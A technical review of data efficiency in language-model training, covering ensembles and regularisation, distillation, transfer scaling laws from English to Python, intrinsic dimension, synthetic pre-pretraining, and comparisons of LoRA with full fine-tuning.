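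Kim and colleagues also cite a theory from Allen-Zhu and Li that when any one of several features is enough to make a prediction, a single network tends to learn just one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Either account would explain why models that made more passes over the data with less weight decay were worse individually but better as an ensemble. This tuning lowered the limit on the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27.

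The final estimate was 3.17, with both the number of models and their size growing without limit. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Trained or extrapolated | Loss in nats | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | Trained | 3.75 | None (baseline) |
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | – | 2.09-fold |
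| One regularised model, unlimited size | Extrapolated | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models, original settings | Extrapolated | 3.34 | – |
| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models, retuned | Extrapolated | 3.27 | – |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | – | 3.75-fold |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

### How far to trust an extrapolated limit

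The 3.75-fold saving is the safer figure because it comes from an ensemble that was actually trained. The 5.17-fold saving depends on two successive extrapolations. Kim and colleagues first extrapolated the number of models at each of four sizes, then fitted another curve to the four resulting limits and extrapolated that to larger models. When they repeated the single-model experiment with three random seeds, its estimated limit moved by at most 0.02. Noise therefore seems to have little effect on that estimate, but the test can't show whether the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest models.

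Small errors in the loss also turn into large errors in the saving. Kim and colleagues fitted a data law of the form $E + A/D^{\alpha}$ to each recipe, using 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The exponents came out between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share a floor and an exponent, the saving is

$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

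where $D'$ is the amount of text the standard recipe would need. With a floor of 1.9, the standard recipe has 1.85 nats left to remove and the joint limit has 1.27, a ratio of about 1.46. Since $1/\alpha$ is about 4.3, that becomes a saving of about fivefold. If the true limit were 3.27 instead of 3.17, the saving would be only about 3.6-fold.

The limit of 3.17 is an estimate for one family of recipes, and other recipes could get a lower loss from the same text. A change of settings was enough to lower a similar limit from 3.34 to 3.27.

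### Distillation

Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into one 300-million-parameter model. They had the ensemble generate text without any prompt, then trained the new model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best single model trained without distillation had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble had 3.32, and the distilled model had 3.36, so the distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

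More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter model could teach another of the same size to outperform it. The student roughly matched the 3.43 limit, even though the generated text contained no information that wasn't already in the corpus or in the random choices made during training. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the student learns the teacher's clues and also finds others of its own, which makes it something like an ensemble of two. Other researchers have found that models get worse when they train on their own output, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text mixed into the training data with preventing this.

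The models with lower losses also did better on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, which Kim and colleagues used only after they had chosen their training recipes. The best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by 9% on average.

### A 17.5-fold saving in mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a finished base model on specialised text. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical dataset of 73 billion. Training with the dataset developers' settings raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches raised it to 34.5%, repeating the data to 35.8%, and averaging eight models to 40.6%. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the developers' settings scored 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed.

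The comparison favors the ensemble because the 73-billion-token run didn't use smaller batches, which alone added nearly 4 points on the same 4 billion tokens. Retuning the run on the full dataset would probably have raised its score and reduced the data saving. Heavier weight decay didn't help here, although it mattered a lot when training from scratch.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition on the same problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Q Labs opened it in February with a single heavily regularised model that had a loss of 3.402. By 19 March, Q Labs had an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, that matched an ordinary model trained on ten times as many tokens. In late April, the lowest loss was 3.001.

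In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They let the learning rate fall and jump back up every two passes, and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each copy after the first few trained partly on the text and partly to match the probabilities of the copy before it. They then used a small held-out set to choose each copy's weight in the average. With 256 passes in total, this gave a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. With 960 passes it reached 2.987, which they count as a 12.9-fold saving.

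The 12.9-fold saving is two and a half times Kim's, but the two methods were measured against different baselines. The 12.9 comes from a comparison with ordinary models from nanochat, the codebase that Slowrun builds on. Those models had a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens, and Slowrun's opening model already had a saving of nearly fourfold over them. Kim and colleagues used a stronger baseline that already repeated its text and had a tuned number of passes. The nanochat curve is also nearly flat by this point, so lowering the loss by just 0.08 raises the saving from 10-fold to 14-fold.

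### Making new text, or starting from something else

Yang and colleagues get more from a corpus by using the connections between its documents. They find pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and train a model to generate the second from the first. The model then generates new documents based on ones drawn at random from the corpus, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

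In their largest test, they trained models with 6 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using only 50 billion unique real tokens. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 58.3% on a set of question-answering benchmarks. Adding synthetic documents raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while using 482 billion unique real tokens instead raised it by 2.3. The synthetic text therefore gave 58% of the benefit of having nearly ten times as much real text. It helped less with predicting held-out text, closing only about a quarter of the gap in perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, on two of the three test sets. The final models all trained on the same number of tokens, but the comparison doesn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

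Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on 164 million tokens of patterns generated by neural cellular automata before training them on any text. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. In models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, training on these patterns first improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training converge up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural-language text. The patterns contain no words or facts, so whatever carries over must be general, perhaps an ability to infer rules from context.

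### The price in computation

Kim's best ensemble has five models, each 140 times the size given by the Chinchilla ratio. If each model made 16 passes over the data, following the researchers' rule of thumb for ensembles, training took about 11,000 times the computation of one pass with a Chinchilla-sized model. The April record in Slowrun took 68 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors, which is roughly 27,000 times the computation of a single ordinary pass.

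Mandal and colleagues' 960 passes process 96 billion tokens in total, and the result matches an ordinary model trained on about 1.3 billion. Their method needs about a thirteenth of the outside text but processes more than 70 times as many tokens, so whether it looks efficient depends on which of the two is counted. Without distillation, an ensemble also takes more compute than a single model each time someone uses it.

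None of these experiments tests the most data-efficient recipes at the scale of a large commercial model. Yang and colleagues come closest with their trillion-token runs, but those test synthetic documents, not heavy regularisation or ensembles. Q Labs says it is an open question whether Slowrun's winning methods work at larger scale. Kim and colleagues found savings of more than fivefold at every size they tried, and they predict from their fitted laws that this will continue, but their largest corpus had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Kimi K2 trained on. If a fivefold saving held at that scale, Kimi K2 would still have needed about 3 trillion tokens.

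## From English text to Python code: how much fine-tuning data pretraining replaces

The recipes that Kim and colleagues tested start from random weights and need about a fifth of the usual text. Starting from a model already trained on other data can sometimes require hundreds of times less data for the new task. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving at OpenAI by calculating how much less Python code a model needs after training on English.

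### Counting the saving in characters of Python

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of many sizes on Python files from GitHub. Some started from random weights. Others had first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Each model trained on its Python data until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

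Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from random weights needs more Python to get there. The additional amount, $D_T$, is the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed the law

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the ones that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with Chinchilla's.

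Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is something like 10,000 lines. For English pretraining the law gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters},$$

or about 475 times the size of the fine-tuning set. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their measured curves, so the formula can be out by a factor of two at any one point.

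| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $D_T$ in the example | $D_T/D_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 142 million | 475 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 545 million | 1,800 |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold would raise $D_T$ about 2.4-fold, roughly the same effect as increasing the amount of Python data a hundredfold. When Hernandez and colleagues increased model size while keeping a small Python dataset fixed, the models trained from scratch stopped improving, but the pretrained ones kept improving. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in particle physics, where the benefit of the best pretraining data grew with model size.

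The English text probably contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. Adding another 0.3% of Python to the text raised this equivalent amount 4.5-fold, but it should only have doubled if stray code were the whole explanation. Each added character was worth about 3.5 characters to a model starting from scratch, so the English must have made the code more useful, though stray code may still explain part of the result.

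In the worked example, pretraining on 24 billion characters of English replaced 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 characters of English for each character of Python. This is a very inefficient use of data for anyone who only wants a Python model and can get the Python. It makes sense when Python is scarce, or when the same pretrained weights will also be the starting point for many other tasks.

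### When the head start fades

Because $\alpha$ is well below 1, the transferred data grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning set. With 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the multiple in the example falls from 475 to about 72. The law also holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime. They estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to get within about 1% of its loss with unlimited Python, and defined the low-data regime as at most a tenth of that amount.

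With more than about 100 million characters of Python, small models of 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. The pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of data that should have been practically unlimited for their size. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to make the weights hard to change. However, they had used training settings chosen for from-scratch runs on English, and thought better tuning might fix the problem. They also left open whether large models would behave differently.

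In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 2 billion parameters, on one language at a time, starting either from random weights or from a checkpoint trained on hundreds of languages. The models that started from the checkpoint had lower losses at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. That is 72 to 142 tokens per parameter, several times the Chinchilla ratio, so the multilingual start becomes a handicap only when a developer has a lot of text in one language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why training from scratch eventually does better.

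Pretraining for too long can hurt a model's performance after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning set is small. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, after training both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so any later change, including fine-tuning, does more damage to what the model already knew. This is nearly the opposite of ossification.

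### Twenty examples or three

A toy Bayesian learner shows why the starting point can matter so much. It starts with $2^{20}$ (about a million) equally likely rules, one of which is correct. Each example has a yes-or-no answer, and the learner discards every rule that predicts the wrong answer. A well-chosen example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs about 20 examples. If earlier training has left only 8 plausible rules, it needs about 3.

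The second learner isn't any better at learning, since it discards rules in exactly the same way as the first. It needs fewer new examples because its earlier training has already ruled out most of the rules. If each rule is a row of 20 switches, the earlier training has already set 17 of them. This saves nothing for a single task, because 17 earlier examples plus 3 new ones is still 20. But if a thousand tasks share those 17 settings, learning each task from scratch takes 20,000 examples in total, while learning the shared settings once and the other three for each task takes 3,017.

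Pretraining plausibly works in a similar way. Python code contains a lot of English in its comments and function names, and a model pretrained on English doesn't have to learn those words again. Hernandez and colleagues used similar training settings for the pretrained models and those trained from scratch, so the difference in how much Python they needed came mainly from the starting weights. This fits Knoche's point about priors. Some researchers go further and say that fine-tuning often only brings out what the model could already do.

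The learning rule still matters. A learner that got only half a bit from each example would need 40 examples in the first case and 6 in the second. The savings that Kim and colleagues found came from a better learning rule rather than a better starting point.

A learner that gives the correct rule a prior probability of $p$ needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ examples. Suppose earlier training splits half the probability evenly among 8 favoured rules and the other half evenly among the remaining million. The learner then needs about 4 examples if the correct rule is one of the favoured 8, and about 21 if it isn't, which is one more than it would need without earlier training. A more confident prior adds more examples when it is wrong, but enough data will always correct it unless it gives the correct rule zero probability.

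The analogy with gradient descent is loosest here, because the ossified models didn't recover with more data. Training adjusts one set of weights in small steps rather than crossing candidate rules off a list, and the result depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the examples. Good weights may exist that training from a given start never reaches. Gradient descent also rarely gets everything it could out of an example in one pass, which is why fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. The toy numbers show why a prior saves data, but they aren't suitable for predicting how much it saves.

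### A few hundred directions

If pretraining leaves little to learn, fine-tuning should need only a small change to the model. One way to test this is to restrict how the weights can move. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced this method for networks trained from scratch, and *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to pretrained language models.

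They freeze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and write the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z),$$

where $z$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. Training can then move the model in only $d$ directions, chosen at random before it sees the task. They repeat this with different values of $d$ and look for the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. This is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

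For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, the answer was 207 on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 examples. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it was 774. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 on the first task and 8,030 on the second.

Random directions can work because fine-tuning has many good solutions. In three-dimensional space, a line drawn in a random direction will almost certainly miss a given point but cross a given infinite plane, because the plane fixes only one coordinate and leaves the other two free. Similarly, if a task constrains only 200 combinations of weights and leaves millions of others free, a random search space with a little over 200 dimensions should usually contain a solution. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian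 and colleagues (2026) developed a formula for how many dimensions are needed. It depends on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, and on how far and in which direction the solution lies from the start. They don't claim that a few thousand numbers are enough to train every large network.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as pretraining continued, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks. Among published models, bigger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but that comparison is weaker because their pretraining also differed. The RoBERTa-Base run stopped after 200,000 updates, so its results don't conflict with the harm that Springer and colleagues found after trillions of tokens.

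A theoretical bound connects $d$ to sample efficiency. For a model trained in this restricted way on $m$ examples, the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training set by at most order $\sqrt{d/m}$. To keep the bound the same on the sentence task, BERT-Base would need nearly eight times as many examples as RoBERTa-Large. But the bound is an upper limit with an unspecified constant, and Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space.

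The 90% threshold is also generous. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%. Random guessing already scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, so the 207 numbers may account for only about three quarters of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The numbers still take up very little space, less than a kilobyte.

These findings helped to inspire LoRA, which Prasad, Joshi and colleagues later used in place of random projections in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on primary-school mathematics problems, varying only how the training answers were written. When the answers were short programs, about 1.5 million trainable parameters were enough to reach a fixed training accuracy. When the training data gave only final answers, reaching the same accuracy required 5.2 billion. This is more than the model itself has, which is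 possible because LoRA writes each correction as two matrices. Average accuracy on test problems was 46% with programs and 7% with only final answers.

LoRA parameters and random directions aren't comparable, so these figures don't show that intrinsic dimension has gone up since 2020. They do show that intrinsic dimension depends on how the examples present the task as well as on the model. Adding two irrelevant steps to short solutions raised it from 3.9 million to 533 million. Solutions that the base model already found easy to predict also tended to give better results, as one would expect if fine-tuning relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. The training signal matters too. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer trainable parameters with reinforcement learning than with supervised examples.

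### What more pretraining can't replace

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the model and the amount of Python but not the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes all but the model's size in the formula

$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is again the loss that nothing can remove. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves $G$, the transfer gap, as it was. When the gap is small, a well-pretrained model needs little fine-tuning data. When it is large, a developer soon reaches the point where only more data from the target task will help.

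A developer can also change when the model sees the target data. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. In some runs they also mixed the specialised data into pretraining, as at most 5% of the tokens. For music, a model that had seen the data during pretraining matched the best result of ordinary pretraining with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The figures were 1.56 for proofs and 1.40 for chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text.

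The main benefit was less overfitting. During fine-tuning on the specialised data alone, the test loss began to rise after about five passes. A model that had already trained on the music data 33 times, mixed sparsely into web text, still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one new to it. The final loss improved by only 0.8% to 2.0%. Even so, holding a small dataset back until fine-tuning doesn't make the best use of it.

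### Learning from brackets before learning from text

Some of the most direct evidence that training supplies a reusable prior comes from models trained first on data without words, such as the cellular automata used by Lee, Han and colleagues. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that sequences of matched brackets helped models learn English afterwards, while random strings made them worse. Too many brackets also did harm. Training therefore helps only if the prior it supplies suits what the model learns next.

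Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tried this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, 500 updates on nested brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of later pretraining, in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The same number of extra updates on ordinary text made little difference. The kinds of data that helped were those that made models better at retrieving information from much earlier in the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence for earlier researchers' idea that nested brackets teach something like grammar.

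In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) isolated part of such a prior. They trained models on natural language, then reset the tokenizer and everything tied to particular words so that no vocabulary could carry over. Much of the remaining advantage came from an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After 30 million words of further training, a randomly initialized model with only this circuit copied in had about 80% of the full advantage, and one with a hand-built circuit had all of it. The advantage then faded as ordinary models formed the same circuit themselves.

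It is less clear whether training on brackets is worth the computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares methods that use the same total amount of computation. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating that text gave better results than using some of the computation to train on any of the synthetic data.

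## LoRA Without Regret: does training fewer weights need fewer examples?

Fine-tuning can work with a few thousand examples, and it can also work with a few million trainable weights. A model with fewer weights to adjust might need less data, but these two facts don't establish that. LoRA makes the idea easy to test, because one can train the same model on the same examples, once with a small adapter and once with all weights trainable, and see which learns faster.

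### Two thin matrices

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $W$ stays frozen and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank, $r$, is the number of rows in $A$ and of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

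Each row of $A$ picks out one direction in the layer's input, and the adapter adds the matching column of $B$ to the output in proportion. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to only 16 directions in each matrix's input, however long it trains. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter would have as many trainable numbers as the original matrix at rank 2,048, but it could make every possible change only at rank 4,096.

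$A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the correction is initially zero and training begins from the pretrained model. If both started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient of each depends on the other. Dividing by $r$ makes the correction an average over the $r$ directions instead of a sum, which keeps early training almost the same at every rank. After training, a developer can add the correction to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

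### One learning curve for both methods

John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates in every condition. Each run went through its data once, so plots of loss against training steps also show how loss changes with the number of examples.

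"LoRA Without Regret" found that LoRA, with enough rank and with adapters on every layer, reached a given loss after about the same number of examples as full fine-tuning. This was true even though full fine-tuning trains far more parameters. A rank-256 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 0.7 billion trainable parameters, and full fine-tuning has more than ten times as many. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't explain why fine-tuning needs so few examples. A much more likely explanation is that both methods start from the same pretrained weights.

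With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one of the two datasets and worse on the other. Thinking Machines Lab thinks these differences may be random variation.

Lower ranks followed the shared curve at first and then fell behind it, generally sooner when the rank was lower. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so LoRA then needed more examples than full fine-tuning to reach the same loss.

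### Which layers, how large a batch, what learning rate

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but most of a model's weights are in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million parameters learned markedly worse than MLP-only LoRA with 240 million, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the layers with the most parameters most influence how a model learns early in fine-tuning, so an adapter that skips them behaves differently from full fine-tuning even on tiny datasets.

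LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, in which the model processes many examples before each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the methods widened as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't close it. This is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer loses little by keeping batches small.

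The learning rate is the easiest thing to get wrong when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but could not fully explain why. Using one rate for both methods would make LoRA seem to learn more slowly than it can. Even setting the rates ten times apart doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which used preset rates with that ratio, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 84.6% to 82.6% at classifying prompts for safety. Both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so tuning them could have closed the gap. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly found that competing versions of LoRA reached similar peak performance once the learning rate was tuned for each.

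### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab says low-rank adapters fall behind because an adapter learns more slowly once it runs out of capacity. To predict when that happens, we need to know how much a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter in experiments with invented biographies. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6.

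Morris and colleagues trained small models from scratch on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries exactly 11 bits, each string carries 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. If a trained model's total loss on a string is 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. As they added strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off.

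The two figures differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can supply when asked, such as a person's birthday, after reading them in varied sentences. They don't count anything the model stores about wording. With random strings, every token counts and the model only has to repeat what it saw. The random strings were also seen more often. Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each fact 1,000 times, while a 7-million-parameter model trained for a million steps on about 35,000 random strings, just enough to fill it, would see each string more than 50,000 times. No single figure holds for every kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for example, found only about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels.

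Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string experiment with adapters. On a very small model, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, while a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. They also compared adapters on different layers, each with about 37,000 trainable parameters. An adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention layers stored 2.03, which fits the poor results of attention-only LoRA.

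A LoRA adapter that covers every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. This gives the following rough capacities.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | 5 million bits | 9 million bits |
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 144 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits | 576 million bits |
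| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits | 2.3 billion bits |

Since the loss on typical fine-tuning data is around 1 bit per token, a rank-16 adapter could in principle memorise about 80 million tokens. In reinforcement learning, where the signal is much smaller, even a rank-1 adapter was enough.

But an adapter can have room for something and still learn it slowly. Tan and colleagues also hid random eight-digit numbers in the training data for a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters. After three exposures to a number, the adapter had stored only 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, and after twelve, 18.9. The numbers totaled less than a thousand bits and the adapter had room for millions, so the limit was its learning speed rather than its capacity.

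Tan and colleagues also tried attaching adapters to a frozen network with random weights. When the scale of the network's output was trained too, these adapters could store slightly more than adapters on a pretrained network. So pretraining doesn't increase how much an adapter can store. It presumably helps fine-tuning by leaving less to store, because a pretrained model already predicts most of a sensible answer but nothing about a random string.

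### When LoRA needs more data

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and they too tuned the learning rate for each method.

The gap was largest in continued pretraining. LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% of a set of short programming problems after training on 20 billion tokens of Python. Full fine-tuning solved 21.8% after 4 billion tokens and 26.3% after 20 billion, so LoRA needed about five times as much text for a similar score. When trained on web pages about mathematics, LoRA's best score was below full fine-tuning's score after a quarter of the tokens.

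This is consistent with the capacity argument. At 1 bit per token, 20 billion tokens carry 20 billion bits, about 15 times what a rank-256 adapter can hold at 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA does worse on datasets of this size.

The results on instruction data are harder to explain. Biderman and colleagues trained on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. After four passes, LoRA solved 35.8% of the test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, matching full fine-tuning's best score. According to the table above, a rank-64 adapter could store the whole dataset four times over, so it should have matched full fine-tuning too. One possible reason it didn't is that the capacity figures describe adapters after very long training. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter had already dropped to 1 when a model saw each fact 100 times,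 which is still far more passes than fine-tuning normally uses. The bits-per-parameter rule is much more reliable for showing that an adapter is too small than for showing that it is big enough.

On a set of mathematics questions, LoRA at rank 256 took eight passes through the data to reach 63.4%, while full fine-tuning reached 64.1% in two. On Tülu-v2-mix, a general instruction dataset, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at low ranks.

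Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight change from full fine-tuning has a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's. This doesn't show that the task requires a high-rank change, because nothing in full fine-tuning favors a low-rank solution, even where one would work equally well.

### The 2026 replications

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models and four datasets from business customers, with one pass through 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning had a real but small advantage. Its loss was equal or lower in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 kept a median of 98% of the improvement, and the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest dense one. Raising the rank from 64 to 128 gained almost nothing. The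 best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best one for full fine-tuning, rather than 10 times, perhaps partly because the runs were short. Thinking Machines Lab had also seen a higher ratio in short runs.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They fine-tuned models on conversations written by another AI model, to teach them procedures with many branches, such as handling an insurance claim. On a travel-booking procedure with 1,912 training conversations, an AI judge gave full fine-tuning 4.11 out of 5 for task success and the best LoRA adapter 2.54. On the insurance procedure, with a larger model, the scores were 4.47 and 2.10.

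Oddly, the rank-32 travel adapter had a lower loss on held-out conversations than full fine-tuning, 0.81 compared with 0.89. If that is right, two models can predict text about equally well while one is far worse at the job, so the loss curves from Thinking Machines Lab wouldn't show whether LoRA performs tasks as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues did check task performance, using their customers' own evaluations, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

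Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They argue that a different rate wouldn't have helped, because the held-out loss had already reached its minimum and begun to rise. But the learning rate affects both which solution a model reaches and how fast it gets there. They also raised $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, which makes the first updates about eight times larger at rank 128 than at rank 16. This may be why their higher ranks did worse. The gap is too big to dismiss, but I would want a sweep of learning rates before blaming it on low rank.

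### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the average score was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA. Some of this difference is expected, since a model that changes less will both learn less and forget less. But rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's score on the programming questions and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting.

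*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well, but more at high learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that both methods eroded general instruction-following by similar amounts over repeated passes. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still caused a good deal of forgetting, and adding a penalty on harmful changes recovered about 4 percentage points.

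### Can a low rank help when data is scarce?

A small adapter might generalise better from a small dataset because it has less capacity to memorise accidental patterns. Hu and colleagues found some evidence for this. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA beat full fine-tuning with 100 examples, but the two were about equal with 1,000 or 10,000.

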